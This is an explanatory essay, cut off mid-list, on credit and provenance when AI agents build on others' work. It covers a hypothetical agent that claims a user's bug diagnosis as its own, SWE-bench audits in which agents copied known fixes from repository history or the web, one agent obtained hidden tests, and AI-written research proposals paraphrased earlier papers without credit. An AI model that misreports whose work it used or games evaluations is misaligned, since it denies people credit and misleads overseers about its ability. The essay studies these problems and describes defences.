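# Credit attribution and provenance when AI agents build on other people's work

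## Credit, provenance and plagiarism when an agent does the work

AI agents now repair software, write research papers and prove theorems. Nearly all of that work builds on what other people wrote, including bug reports, manuals, earlier code, published papers and sometimes unpublished drafts. *Provenance* is the history of a result, including the sources, people, models and steps it came from. *Attribution* is the statement of whose work the result rests on, such as a citation or an author line. A good attribution summarizes the provenance fairly. When an agent does the work, errors in this summary can go unnoticed, because the agent or the company running it writes the summary and most readers never see the history.

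Suppose a calendar program crashes whenever it exports an event that has no end time. Someone reports the crash on the project's website, and another user, Dana, replies that the date parser returns an empty value for such events and that one extra check before the export stops the crash. A company then asks an agent to fix the bug. The agent reads Dana's reply, adds the check and runs the tests, which pass. It then reports, "I identified and fixed the root cause." The agent did fix the bug, but it was Dana who identified the cause.

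### The run and its record

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor, a shell (a window for typed commands) or web search. The model itself only produces text. The software around it, the *harness*, carries out its tool calls, returns the results and controls which files and websites it can reach. In a test, the harness also records the run. This record, the *trajectory*, contains every message, tool call and tool result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome with the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may say at the end that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. In the calendar case, the outcome is fine, but the agent's report misstates how it got there, and inspecting the finished program won't reveal this.

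The software terms come from GitHub, a site where many programmers keep and discuss their code. A *repository* holds a project's files and the revision history of each. A *commit* is one saved change, with a unique ID and a record of who made it and when. An *issue* is a bug report, suggestion or question about the repository, with its own discussion thread. A *pull request* is a proposed change that the project's collaborators accept or reject. So Dana's cure is in an issue thread, and the agent's check is in a commit inside a pull request. GitHub's "blame" view shows who last changed each line of a file, and for the new line it will show the account the agent worked under. Dana's name will appear in the code's history only if someone types it into the commit message.

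### Three routes into the result

Other people's work can reach an agent through its training, through what it reads during the run, or through hints and partial results that people or other agents give it. In *The Provenance Problem*, Earp, Yuan and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction for scholars who write with a chatbot. They blame the user most when the user supplied the uncredited source, and less when the model looked it up. They find the hardest case to be the one where the idea comes from the model's training.

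A source is easiest to trace when the agent reads it during the run. The trajectory records the request for the issue thread, the text of Dana's reply and the step at which the reply arrived, so anyone with the trajectory can see that the diagnosis came from outside. But usually the operator has the trajectory and the project's volunteers don't.

Training leaves almost no record of which sources an agent's work draws on. If the thread is two years old and the model trained on it, the agent may write the right check at first sight, with no web request in the record. Mossel (2026) explains in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* that current models keep no mapping from generated text back to the documents behind it, so nobody can simply look up the source afterwards. Outsiders cannot search the training data of the major commercial models either, though he names IBM's Granite family as an exception.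 The remaining evidence is circumstantial, such as a close match with an older text and a date that makes exposure plausible. Known answers can also leak into coding benchmarks through training.

Hints given to an agent leave traces in scattered places. An engineer may have typed "look at the date parser" into the prompt, or a second agent may have passed along a partial diagnosis. Mossel complains that claims of AI discovery generally come without the transcript, so readers cannot tell how much the scientists supplied. A single transcript may not be enough, because many models carry summaries from one chat into the next.

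Experiments with planted hints suggest that the agent's own account can't reliably fill these gaps. Researchers typically give a model a multiple-choice question with a hint attached, for instance that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. They then check whether the model switches to that answer and whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. In *Lie to Me* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in 93.0% of its reasoning traces and 0.0% of its final answers; for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale the figures were 97.8% and 5.3%. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) found that models often use a bare answer without mentioning it, but more often mention a hint in the form of an equation. A one-line fix like Dana's is more like the bare answer. These experiments used quiz questions, so the rates may differ for bug reports, but they are a reason to read the whole trajectory and not just the closing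 message.

### Exposure, copying and dependence

Even a complete trajectory can show *exposure*, meaning that the agent had access to a given work, but not what the agent did with it. An agent *retrieves* a solution if it finds and reuses an existing one, and *derives* a solution if it works it out without having seen it. A result *counterfactually depends* on a source if nobody would have got the result without that source.

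Two versions of the calendar case show how these differ. In the first, the agent pastes Dana's line verbatim, but the crash message already pointed to the empty value, and the agent would have written the same check five minutes later. In the second, the agent learns from Dana only that the fault is in the date parser, then rewrites the parser in a way she never suggested. The new code shares no text with her reply, so a similarity checker would pass it, but without her the agent would have kept searching the export code, which didn't contain the fault. If the agent says "I identified the root cause," it misstates what happened in both versions. As a claim about the agent's ability, the statement is roughly fair in the first version but badly misleading in the second.

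The direct test for dependence is to delete Dana's reply and rerun the agent many times, since runs vary. Suppose it fixes the bug in 90 of 100 runs with the reply and in 60 of 100 without it. Then, sampling error aside, at least 30 of the 90 successes needed her help. We can't tell which 30, so for any single run we can only give a probability that it depended on her reply. *Thought Branches* (2025) applies the same idea within a model's reasoning, restarting it from different points to find where a hint takes effect, because a hint can shift the answers even when the reasoning never mentions it. Conversely, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that a model may mention a cue in a final check of its answer even though the cue played no part in reaching that answer.

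This experiment is mostly impractical when the exposure came through training, because it would require a second model trained without the thread. Earp and colleagues offer a rough scale instead. A ubiquitous text such as the Bible almost certainly shaped any output that resembles it, and a well-known paper in a small field probably did too. With an obscure article from 1975, the model might have arrived at the idea by chance even if the article had never existed, in which case it is unclear whether the article's author has lost anything.

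### Whether it is correct, whether it is new, and who produced it

The passing tests in the calendar case show that the fix works, but they are no evidence that it was new or that the agent found it. Announcements of AI results regularly conflate these claims, and mathematics has a well-documented example of how much they can differ.

In December 2025 a Google DeepMind team ran a mathematics agent called Aletheia on 700 problems listed as open in a public database of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that human graders could firmly call 200 of the answers right or wrong, and that 63 of these were technically correct. Only 13 answered the question Erdős had meant; the rest relied on a flawed or ambiguous statement of the problem. Nine of the 13 problems already had solutions in the literature,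 five of which Aletheia itself had found. That left four results that seemed new, down from an earlier count of nine. Every reduction came from checking the literature rather than from finding a mathematical error, and the team found this search harder than checking the proofs.

Authorship was even harder to establish. In four cases Aletheia produced a correct solution and people later found an independent one in print. The team checked the agent's reasoning logs to make sure it had not copied the published argument during the run. They could not rule out that the model had absorbed the argument in training, directly or through some intermediate text, a danger they call "subconscious plagiarism". The paper also describes a case similar to Dana's reply. A solution to problem 205 by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro resembles a heuristic argument that a user, Wouter van Doorn, had posted in that problem's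 discussion thread. The resemblance suggests that the model may have seen the post, but does not prove it by itself.

The AI had a stronger claim to credit for Problem 728. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that participants in the online discussion first concluded that AI had solved it autonomously. One of them, who had often found earlier literature behind supposed AI firsts, then searched for a previous solution and found none. The paper acknowledges that no search can prove there isn't one. Even if the result is new, Feng and colleagues judge that GPT-5.2 Pro's argument for the problem drew on earlier work by the number theorist Carl Pomerance.

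Mathematicians who track these problems keep a wiki that sorts results separately by how much people contributed and by what was in the literature. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), it lists about 60 cases with little human involvement and no comparable literature on record. In about 25 more, comparable literature surfaced only afterwards, and in just under 40, people knew of it beforehand. Well over 100 entries involve significant human work. An *autonomy claim*, which states how much the AI did without human help, needs its own evidence. When a computer checks a proof line by line, it establishes that the conclusion follows from the premises, but not who thought of the proof.

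### Reuse is normal

The agent did nothing wrong by using Dana's fix. Anyone may freely use, modify and share open-source software, and Dana posted her reply so that somebody would apply it. An agent that ignored the thread and spent an hour rediscovering the check would be a worse engineer. Science works in a similar way. Frye (2020) writes in *Plagiarize This Paper* that academics "encourage copying, so long as we get credit". In *AI Didn’t Steal the Mathematician’s Work, Sam Altman Did*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) gives the example of a seminar listener who spots the missing last step. The listener should take it to the speaker, who will then acknowledge the help or offer co-authorship. Baker argues that if listeners could claim the result as their own, researchers would stop showing unfinished work.

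How much acknowledgement is needed depends on the setting. Martin (2026) observes in *Automated plagiarism* that a biologist need not cite Darwin for evolution. A specific recent idea, however, does need credit. In the calendar case, one sentence would have been enough: "Applied the fix Dana proposed in the issue thread; tests pass."

Leaving that sentence out gives someone credit they have not earned and denies someone else credit they have earned, two harms that Earp and colleagues distinguish. It also makes criticism of the idea harder to find. If a third user had replied that Dana's check breaks recurring events, a maintainer who followed a link to the thread would see the warning, but one who read only "root cause" would have no reason to look for it.

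A label disclosing that an AI did the work repairs only the first kind of damage and does nothing for Dana. The law professors Lemley and Ouellette make this point in *Plagiarism, Copyright, and AI* (2025). They also distinguish plagiarism from bad scholarship, such as not knowing the relevant literature, and from copyright infringement, which concerns economic rights in a work. Copying can be legal and still misstate where an idea came from.

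### Intent, and who can plagiarise

Plagiarism means presenting another's words, code or ideas as one's own without acknowledgement. People disagree about whether it requires intent, partly because they don't distinguish the act of plagiarism from the offence of research misconduct. For research with US Public Health Service funding, the Code of Federal Regulations, under *Plagiarism* (2024), defines the act as "appropriation of another person's ideas, processes, results, or words, without giving appropriate credit", with no mention of intent. The US health department rule that contains this definition, *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), does require that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly for a finding of misconduct. The Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on State of Mind* (2026) explains that recklessness means indifference to a *known*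 risk, so it is not enough that the person should have taken more care. Honest error does not count as misconduct.

Earp and colleagues report that most scholarly codes treat plagiarism as misconduct whether or not the author intended it. They also discuss cryptomnesia, in which people reproduce an idea they once encountered and sincerely believe it is their own. Even so, they conclude that a scholar who publishes model output without knowing that it repeats an old paper has not plagiarised in the conventional sense, though the paper's author still gets no credit.

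The federal rule would not apply to a calendar bug, but its reasoning fits well enough. A manager who forwards the agent's report without opening the thread has probably made an honest mistake. But if the manager has seen agents claim other people's diagnoses before, forwarding the next report unchecked is much closer to reckless.

Whether the agent itself plagiarised is a separate dispute. Van Woudenberg, Ranalli and Bracker (2024) argue in *Authorship and ChatGPT* that ChatGPT cannot assert anything, has no beliefs or intentions and cannot take responsibility for a text. If the same holds for the calendar agent, "I identified the root cause" is nobody's claim until the company passes it on. Martin finds that kind of view reasonable but argues that it makes sense to call a model a plagiarist because it does what human plagiarists do, much like a speechwriter who steals the lines that a politician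 then delivers. Mossel likewise writes of "automated plagiarism", a misattribution built into how models generate text, regardless of what the user intends. It spreads, he writes, when the model reports that its search found no earlier source and the human then declares the result new.

The choice of word matters less than who has to put things right. Earp and colleagues think some of the blame falls on no one, because a model cannot bear the share that a careless colleague would. Baker, writing about the dispute over OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, holds whoever set the AI in motion fully responsible for what it does. By his reasoning, the company owes Dana a correction even if nobody there opened the thread.

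## Coding agents that find the known fix: the SWE-bench audits

Dana's calendar bug could easily end up in a test for coding agents. Such tests need bugs with a known fix and an automatic way to check an agent's fix, and public repositories hold thousands of them. SWE-bench, the best-known of these tests, consists entirely of bugs that a project has already fixed, and model developers cite its scores as evidence of how well their models program. Since 2024, a series of audits has found agents that passed by locating the project's own fix. The audits are useful for questions of credit because both the original fix and every step the agent took are on record.

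### How a fixed bug becomes a test task

SWE-bench tasks come from merged pull requests that resolve a reported issue and change the project's tests. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark, explains that the agent receives only the issue text and the repository as it stood before the merge. The agent doesn't see the project's own fix, known as the *gold patch*, or the new tests. When the agent has finished, the harness runs those tests on its code. OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*, a guide for people who screened the tasks, is based on the premise that an engineer works from the issue text without seeing the original solution.

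The original SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks from twelve Python projects. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 of these that human reviewers judged solvable, and SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 tasks in nine other languages. SWE-bench Pro, from Scale AI, has 731 public tasks and is meant to test longer work.

The solution to a fixed bug can appear in the issue thread, as it does in Dana's reply. It is also in the repository's history. Git, the program that stores a project's versions, doesn't delete later commits when someone moves the project back to an earlier state. As Gui explains in *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), the move only changes which commits the project's labels point to, and the later commits stay in storage until a clean-up removes them. The merged pull request and every later release of the software are also still on the web. An agent with a shell and a network connection can reach all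 of this.

### Leaks in the issue text and the history

In 2024, Reem Aleithan and colleagues at York University in Canada manually reviewed the tasks that SWE-Agent, an early coding agent, had solved with GPT-4. They found that for 32.67% of the successful patches, the issue report or its comments gave the solution outright, which they called *solution leakage*. After they removed these tasks and others with weak tests, the agent's success rate fell from 12.47% to 3.97%.

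The first figure is too high for a standard run. SWE-bench keeps the comments in a separate field, and the benchmark's team has said on GitHub that leaderboard entries may not use that field in any way, though the original paper didn't state this rule clearly. An agent in a standard run would therefore see the description of the calendar bug but not Dana's reply. Some fixes still leak through the issue description, as in one task from SymPy, an algebra library.

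In 2025 researchers at Meta reported a leak that the rule on comments didn't cover. Agents were looking through the repository's history and reading the fix in commits made after the date of the task. In one run a Claude model wrote that the bug was already fixed in later versions of pytest, a testing tool, and that it should apply the same fix. The SWE-bench team said its code for hiding later commits was insufficient, and it released repaired environments. It also said the problem affected a tiny fraction of runs, but it based this estimate on a quick search.

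Later in 2025, two checks roughly agreed with the team's view. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, used language models to review its old test records. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how each reviewer model worked from a rubric of known tricks with examples, and how people then confirmed the hits. CAISI found that OpenAI's o3 had solved 2 of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks by reading a newer version of the code. Claude Opus 4 had opened some future commits but never the one with the fix. In their summary of the work, Hamin and Edelman estimate that such lookups occurred in at least 0.1% of the SWE-bench Verified records. The problem also occurred outside this benchmark. According to NIST, CAISI's parent agency, Scale AI found that scores fell by about 15% once it blocked a site that hosted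 many test answers.

The other check is a script, published by SWE-bench (2025), that tests whether an agent's patch contains every changed block of the gold patch verbatim. On SWE-bench Verified, the average submission matched in 6.7% of tasks, and the team planned to question anyone above 20%. One submission reached 78.7%, but it included a file with 2,236 answers, and the test has only 500 tasks. On those 500 tasks, its rate was 3.2%. The check misses any agent that reads the fix and then writes it differently, and a one-line fix can match by coincidence.

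In February 2026 OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified for a different reason. Its *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that leading models could reproduce gold patches or details of the problem statements from memory, which showed that they had been trained on some of the tasks. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

### Cursor's audit of SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro had the same weakness during the run. Cursor, a company that sells a code editor with built-in agents, examined 731 trajectories of Claude Opus 4.8 on the benchmark at the model's highest effort setting, "Max". In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes how a second agent read the problem statement and full trajectory for each run and decided whether Opus had retrieved the known answer. This auditor didn't see whether the run had passed, so the result couldn't influence its verdict.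 It judged that Opus had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful runs.

In 57% of all trajectories, the agent found the merged pull request or the corrected source file online and reproduced the fix almost verbatim. In 9%, it searched the repository's history for the later commit and took the patch. This was still possible because Cursor had copied its test environments before the SWE-bench team's repair. The 63% covers only successful trajectories, so these two shares needn't add up to it.

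Sometimes the environment gave the agent a reason to search. One task from SWE-bench Multilingual concerned a 2019 bug in jq, a tool for processing data files. The agent tried to reproduce the bug but couldn't, because the copy of jq installed on the test machine was newer than the fix. It concluded that somebody had already fixed the bug and searched for the fix. A few agents went further. One found a copy of the benchmark online, including the hidden tests and gold patch, and another obtained the hidden tests and wrote the expected error message into its code.

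Jain gives no error rate for the auditor, but a similar study does. In *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had three language models judge each trajectory and took the majority verdict. Human readers agreed with the panel on 82.3% of verdicts about whether a lookup had succeeded, and on 93% for runs with an open network and ordinary instructions, the condition most like Cursor's. An automatic auditor therefore seems accurate enough to show that retrieval was common, though the 63% figure is only an estimate.

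Cursor has commercial interests in this study. It trains Composer, a coding model that competes with Opus, and Jain recommends tests built from private code, like the company's CursorBench. However, Composer has the most damaging result in the study.

### The sealed harness

To measure how much agents gained from retrieving fixes, which an audit alone does not show, Cursor reran the tasks in a sealed harness. The harness replaces the repository's history with a single commit before the agent starts and restores the history only for scoring. It also blocks network access, except to a list of package registries. The standard score minus the sealed score roughly measures how much access to the history and the network raised the standard score.

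On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 Max fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 Max lost 9.1 points and Composer 2.5 lost 7.5. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point on each benchmark. Jain concludes that newer, more capable models retrieve answers far more often than older ones, but notes that OpenAI's GPT models generally had smaller gaps. Effort also seems to matter, since Opus 4.8 lost only 4.0 points on Multilingual at its medium setting.

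These gaps depend on more than the model. Jain adds that attempts to find the answer became more frequent when Cursor told the model to keep working without stopping. That may explain why Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), at Amazon's cloud division, found a larger loss than Cursor did. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, they removed only the future history from SWE-bench Pro, and Opus 4.6 lost 6.87 points. Cursor had closed both routes and found almost no loss. In their harness, the Amazon team urged Claude models to make 50 or more tool calls, which gives an agent more occasion to go through the history. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) also reports a larger loss than Cursor did for Opus 4.7 on Multilingual, 8.0 points against at most 5.1. The earlier clean-up there had covered only the Python repositories, and agents used the pull-request numbers in the task descriptions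 to find the fixes in the other repositories.

In another test, Gui gave nine models 20 hard tasks from large projects such as Linux, in an environment with no network access or future commit history, where the agent could read the code but not change it. Eight of the models searched for the known fix anyway, some all over the machine's disk, but Opus 4.8 made no real attempt to find it in any of the 20 tasks. So the 63% rate applies to Opus 4.8 in Cursor's open harness, with Cursor's prompts, and isn't a fixed trait of the model.

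Models gain different amounts from retrieval, so blocking it can also change which agent ranks first. Superconductor, a company that tests agents on its customers' code, audited 339 runs on ten of its own pull requests. Rajendhran, in *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench*, reports that 49 of the runs had retrieved the original solution. The top-ranked agent, which ran on the model Grok 4.5, fell to eighth place after the company sealed the environment. *Ouroboros* (2026) presents a coding agent and compares it with another system on SWE-bench Pro. Excluding every task in which either system reached the reference fix changed which system scored higher.

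### How many of the copied fixes the agent needed

In Cursor's measurements, Opus 4.8 Max solved 87.1% of the tasks in the standard harness. The auditor classed 63% of those successes as retrieved fixes, which works out to about 55% of all tasks. The auditor did not class the remaining successes, about 32% of all tasks, as retrieved.

Sealing the harness lowered the agent's score by only 14 points. Suppose the agent still solves every task whose fix it had derived and still fails every task it had failed. Then all 14 lost points come from the 55 points of tasks where it had copied the fix. The agent could solve the remaining 41 points of tasks without copying, which is roughly three quarters of the fixes it retrieved (41/55 ≈ 0.74), or about 300 out of 400 tasks.

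Data from Ludwig and colleagues at NVIDIA allow the same calculation for three other models on SWE-bench Multilingual. The team left the network open and compared ordinary instructions with instructions to build an independent solution and not use later code, later commits or memorized fixes.

| Model | Standard score | Points won with a lookup | Score with lookups blocked or forbidden | Looked-up fixes solved anyway |
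| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.8 Max (Jain) | 87.1 | 55 | 73.0 | 74% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (Ludwig and colleagues) | 89.6 | 72.1 | 76.9 | 82% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (Ludwig and colleagues) | 87.7 | 63.9 | 75.3 | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (Ludwig and colleagues) | 80.6 | 35.7 | 73.4 | 80% |

The last column gives this same estimate and rests on the same assumptions. After the instruction, a few runs still succeeded by looking up the fix, accounting for 2.9 to 5.7 points depending on the model. Not counting these successes lowers the three shares to between 72% and 76%, very close to the figure for Opus.

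In all four cases, agents copied fixes much more often than they needed them. Most of the retrieved fixes resemble the version of the calendar story in which the agent pasted Dana's line without needing it. Gui found that models usually start searching after an honest attempt stalls. But in the open harness, Opus 4.8 must often have searched well before that point, or sealing the harness would have lowered its score more.

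The agent took 63% of its successful patches from the project's developers, but it could have earned most of its score without them. In the sealed harness it still solved 73% of the tasks, a drop of 14 points. These totals don't show which of the roughly 400 retrieved fixes the agent needed. Finding out would require running each task many times under both conditions, as in the experiment of deleting Dana's reply.

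The three-quarters estimate also depends on what else the agent loses when the network is closed. Besides the fix, it loses access to documentation and discussions that a human programmer would normally have. Part of the 14 points may therefore come from losing those resources, in which case the agent needed even fewer of the fixes it copied.

Other leaks push the estimate in the opposite direction. Test makers commonly install a project in its repaired state, so that everything it depends on works, and then roll back only the project's own files. *AuraForge* (2026), a method for building security tasks to train coding agents, describes how a copy of the corrected code can survive among the installed packages. For example, Python's standard installer includes its own copy of the popular library requests, so a fix to requests comes with the installer. *AuraForge* removes the copy, or drops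 the task if its tests can't run without it.

No harness can remove what a model learned in training. In *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025) gave two Claude models only the text of an issue and asked which files the fix would change. This should be nearly impossible without seeing the project. Claude 3.5 named every changed file for 65% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, but for only 12.2% in a comparison set drawn from other popular Python projects. An agent in a sealed harness can therefore still succeed by drawing on memory. The arithmetic shows that the agent could solve three quarters of the copied tasks without looking them up during the run, but the share it could have derived without any earlier exposure may be smaller.

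### DeepSWE and its corrected scores

One way to keep agents from finding existing fixes is to write new tasks. In 2026, the startup Datacurve released DeepSWE, which has 113 tasks across 91 repositories. Datacurve presents the tasks as original. According to Mentat's *The benchmark that caught itself*, an article on a curated technology site, the average solution changes 668 lines in seven files, about five times as much as in the older benchmark.

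Datacurve also reviewed runs on SWE-bench Pro. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 each received the verdict "cheated" in more than 12% of the reviewed runs, because the agent had taken the merged fix from the repository's history. Mentat reports that one Opus version did this in about 18% of its passes and that OpenAI's models didn't do it. That difference between the companies did not last, since versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 accounted for 16 of the 49 runs that retrieved a solution in Superconductor's audit.

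Cursor saw Opus 4.6 lose less than one point when sealed. That result and Datacurve's can both be right if the model looked up fixes in one run out of eight but could have solved nearly all of those tasks anyway. Prompts may also account for some of the difference.

Datacurve's new benchmark then had a leak too. Mentat reports that very low scores for one competing model had to be withdrawn because the testers had installed the tests before the run, "allowing the model to see the acceptance tests". Mentat's headline account presents this as the benchmark retracting its own scores, but the article also attributes the figures to "an auditor", so it is unclear who ran the faulty test. The explanation is also odd, because seeing the tests should raise a score, and these were extremely low. Mentat also mentions errors in routing requests and uneven settings between models, which could lower scores.

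Datacurve sells coding data to AI developers and used an undisclosed model as judge, so its rankings need outside confirmation. The evidence for its DeepSWE tasks is stronger. Ludwig and colleagues found that agents looked for existing solutions in 55.5% to 89.1% of DeepSWE runs under ordinary instructions. But with network access, a successful lookup contributed to a solved task in at most 7.7% of runs, compared with up to 72.1% on SWE-bench Multilingual. Agents searched about as persistently on both benchmarks, but there was much less to find on DeepSWE. Other tests go further by using unpublished problems.

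### When looking up a fix is good engineering

In everyday work, an engineer asked to fix a bug in an old version should check whether a newer version already has the fix. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent that did much the same when asked to fix a security flaw in a program that cleans web pages. The bug description suggested that an old fault had come back, so the agent searched the history for the earlier issue and opened the commit that had fixed it. The paper judges this perfectly reasonable and faults the benchmark for supplying the fix along with the task.

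CAISI objects that a benchmark is supposed to stand in for bugs nobody has fixed yet. An agent couldn't copy the solution to such a bug, so a score that includes copied solutions is poor evidence of how well it would do. This argument is convincing for new bugs but weaker for the common job of carrying a known fix over to an older version of a program, where finding the fix is a large part of the work. A team that wants to measure that skill should give the agent access to the repository history and the web, and report the result as a measure of that skill.

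The audits also define cheating differently. Gui counts reproducing a fix remembered from training as honest work, because the model had that knowledge before the run began, while Ludwig and colleagues class it as an exploit. Gui also accepts a routine look through the full history, even if it happens to turn up later commits. Published "cheating rates" are therefore comparable only if they use the same definition.

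The ordinary instructions in the study by Ludwig and colleagues neither allowed nor forbade the use of outside solutions. When the researchers forbade it, the share of SWE-bench Multilingual runs in which the agent tried to find such a solution fell from between 58.7% and 91.0% to between 9.4% and 14.2%. Most of the lookups under ordinary instructions are therefore better described as the agent using whatever was available, while attempts made despite the ban deserve to be called rule-breaking. Hamin and Edelman avoid the question of blame by defining evaluation cheating by its effect. Under their definition, a model cheats if it solves the task in a way that "subverts the validity of the measurement", whatever the reason. This separates the act from the fault, much as the US rules on research misconduct do for plagiarism.

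A harness can also protect the score without taking away ordinary tools. Cursor deletes the entire history, including old commits that could legitimately explain how a bug arose. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes removing only what came after the issue. Superconductor also keeps the earlier history and blocks GitHub, and after its change only two agents tried to fetch more. Removing only the later history is better for most tests because it leaves the agent the information the original developers had.

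### Whether the agents disclosed the lookup

In Cursor's audit, Jain reports what the agents retrieved and whether the tests passed, but not what the agents wrote in their closing messages. None of the other audits counts how many closing messages mentioned the existing fix either. The score depends only on the code, so the benchmark gives nobody a reason to check the messages.

The agents were often open during the run about copying an existing fix. In one of CAISI's examples, o3 explained that it was going to download the project's own change for "a lesson". In one of Superconductor's, the agent noted that the feature already existed in the main version of the code, found the commit and copied it. Such remarks make the trajectory easy to audit, but they are weak evidence about whether the final report names the source. In the planted-hint experiments of *Lie to Me*, models acknowledged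 the hint much more often in their reasoning than in their final answers. An auditor that already reads the whole SWE-bench trajectory could easily check whether the final report names the source.

The scoring procedure also removes the original author's name. Git's command for copying a whole commit, which a Composer agent used in one of Cursor's examples, normally keeps that name. SWE-bench harnesses then reduce the agent's work to a list of changed lines and run the tests on that, so the name is lost. This does the developer little harm in a benchmark, because nobody will merge the patch. But the published score is misleading, because it credits the model with every fix that passed. Jain asks evaluators to explain their setup when they report results. For Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, a fair report would give the score with open access (87.1%), the score without it (73.0%), and the share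 of open-access successes that came from someone else's fix (63%).

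## Research proposals written by AI: the expert search for copied ideas

The SWE-bench auditors knew the original fix for every task and had a record of every step the agent took. A person judging an AI-written research proposal usually has no such record and doesn't know which of several million papers to compare it with. The proposal may also restate an old idea in new words. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked specialists to search for the sources of such ideas, and report that 12 of 50 AI-written research documents (24%) paraphrased existing work or borrowed significantly from it without credit.

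### How the experts searched

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, and the reviewers rated the AI-written ideas as more novel than the human ones. Those reviewers were judging novelty and had no reason to suspect copying, whereas Gupta and Pruthi told their experts to presume it and look for the original. In replies to their paper's peer reviewers, Gupta and Pruthi compare this to looking for bugs in code, where people who expect bugs find more of them and others can then confirm each one.

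Gupta and Pruthi generated 36 of the documents, three on each of 12 topics, with the agent from the 2024 study. The agent searches the literature and then has a language model write proposals. The model is instructed not to copy or build on the papers the agent retrieves. The other 14 documents were examples shown in earlier papers, some from the 2024 study and some from the AI Scientist, a Sakana AI system that writes whole papers.

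Twelve experts each picked the three proposals, out of five, closest to their own field. They often spent more than an hour on a single proposal. Two experts handled the 14 published examples. The 13 experts included Tarun Gupta, the first author.

The experts scored each document from 1 (completely novel) to 5 (the proposed method mapped one-to-one onto existing work). A 4 meant that the document had borrowed a significant part of its method, which Gupta and Pruthi liken to "mosaic plagiarism". Only scores of 4 and 5 count towards the 24%.

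When a document scored 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi contacted the suspected source's authors and adjusted the score based on their answer. Twelve documents still scored 4 or 5 with the source authors' confirmation. Including unconfirmed cases raises the number to 18, or 36%. Experts found partial overlap in another 32% of the documents. Gupta and Pruthi also mention two documents that scored 1.

### One match, step by step

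One of the published examples from the 2024 study, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", proposes a way to tell how uncertain a language model is of its answer. The matching paper, *Generating with Confidence* (Lin and colleagues, 2023), appeared more than a year earlier. Both methods start from the observation that a model that gives the same answer every time is probably surer than one whose answers vary.

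| Step | AI-written proposal | Existing paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sample | Have the model produce several independent reasoning paths for one problem | Have the model produce several responses to one input |
| Compare | Assess how far the paths cohere with and reinforce each other | Compute a similarity score for each pair of responses |
| Build a graph | Attempts are the nodes; edges show semantic reinforcement | Responses are the nodes; similarities are the weights on the edges |
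| Score the graph | Use properties such as connectivity and centrality | Use the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian matrix |
| Calibrate | Map the score to a calibrated estimate of uncertainty | Calibrate the score so that it reflects the probability of a correct answer |

The fourth row needs explaining because its two descriptions share hardly any words. The Laplacian is a matrix that encodes which nodes a graph connects and how strongly. Its eigenvalues measure connectivity by showing how close the graph is to splitting into separate clusters. Lin and colleagues also use its eigenvectors to place each response at a point in space, and treat distance from the centre, a kind of centrality, as a sign of low confidence. The paper had already worked out the mathematics of the proposal's general idea.

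*Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (2025), which is unrelated to the plagiarism study, describes Lin and colleagues' method in the same order as the proposal: sample responses, compare them in pairs, and derive the uncertainty from a weighted graph. The match therefore doesn't depend on a slanted summary of the older paper. The proposal differs in comparing whole chains of reasoning and in making calibration one of its main steps, whereas Lin and colleagues treat it in an appendix. Still, a researcher who submitted the proposal without citing the 2023 paper would be claiming that paper's central idea as their own.

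### Why ordinary detectors miss a reworded idea

The oldest method of plagiarism detection looks for shared word sequences. The software cuts each document into overlapping runs of, say, six words and counts how many also occur in another document. Code similarity tools work in much the same way. The method works well on pasted text but fails once someone rewrites every sentence. In Times Higher Education's *AI-based fake papers are a new threat to academic publishing*, a journal editor describes more than 20 manuscripts that closely followed published studies in structure, methods and even figures. They looked like AI rewrites, and their text similarity was abnormally low.

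Embeddings can match passages that have similar meanings but different wording. An embedding model turns each passage into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings, and the software ranks papers by how close their lists are. This search would probably place the resonance proposal near Lin and colleagues' paper, but it would also place the proposal near many other papers on uncertainty in language models, since closeness reflects a shared topic as well as a shared method. A single list for a whole document also mixes the one paragraph that contains the borrowed idea with everything else.

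A newer approach is to search for candidate papers and have a language model compare each with the proposal. The model can identify the same method under different names, but only if the search has found the right paper. A keyword search for "semantic resonance" is unlikely to find a paper about graph Laplacians. Beel et al. (2025) found this weakness in the AI Scientist, whose keyword searches led to poor judgements of novelty.

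To see which stage fails, Gupta and Pruthi had an agent running on GPT-4o write 480 proposals, each deliberately copied from a single paper. They then tried several detectors:

- GPT-4 and Claude models, working from memory alone
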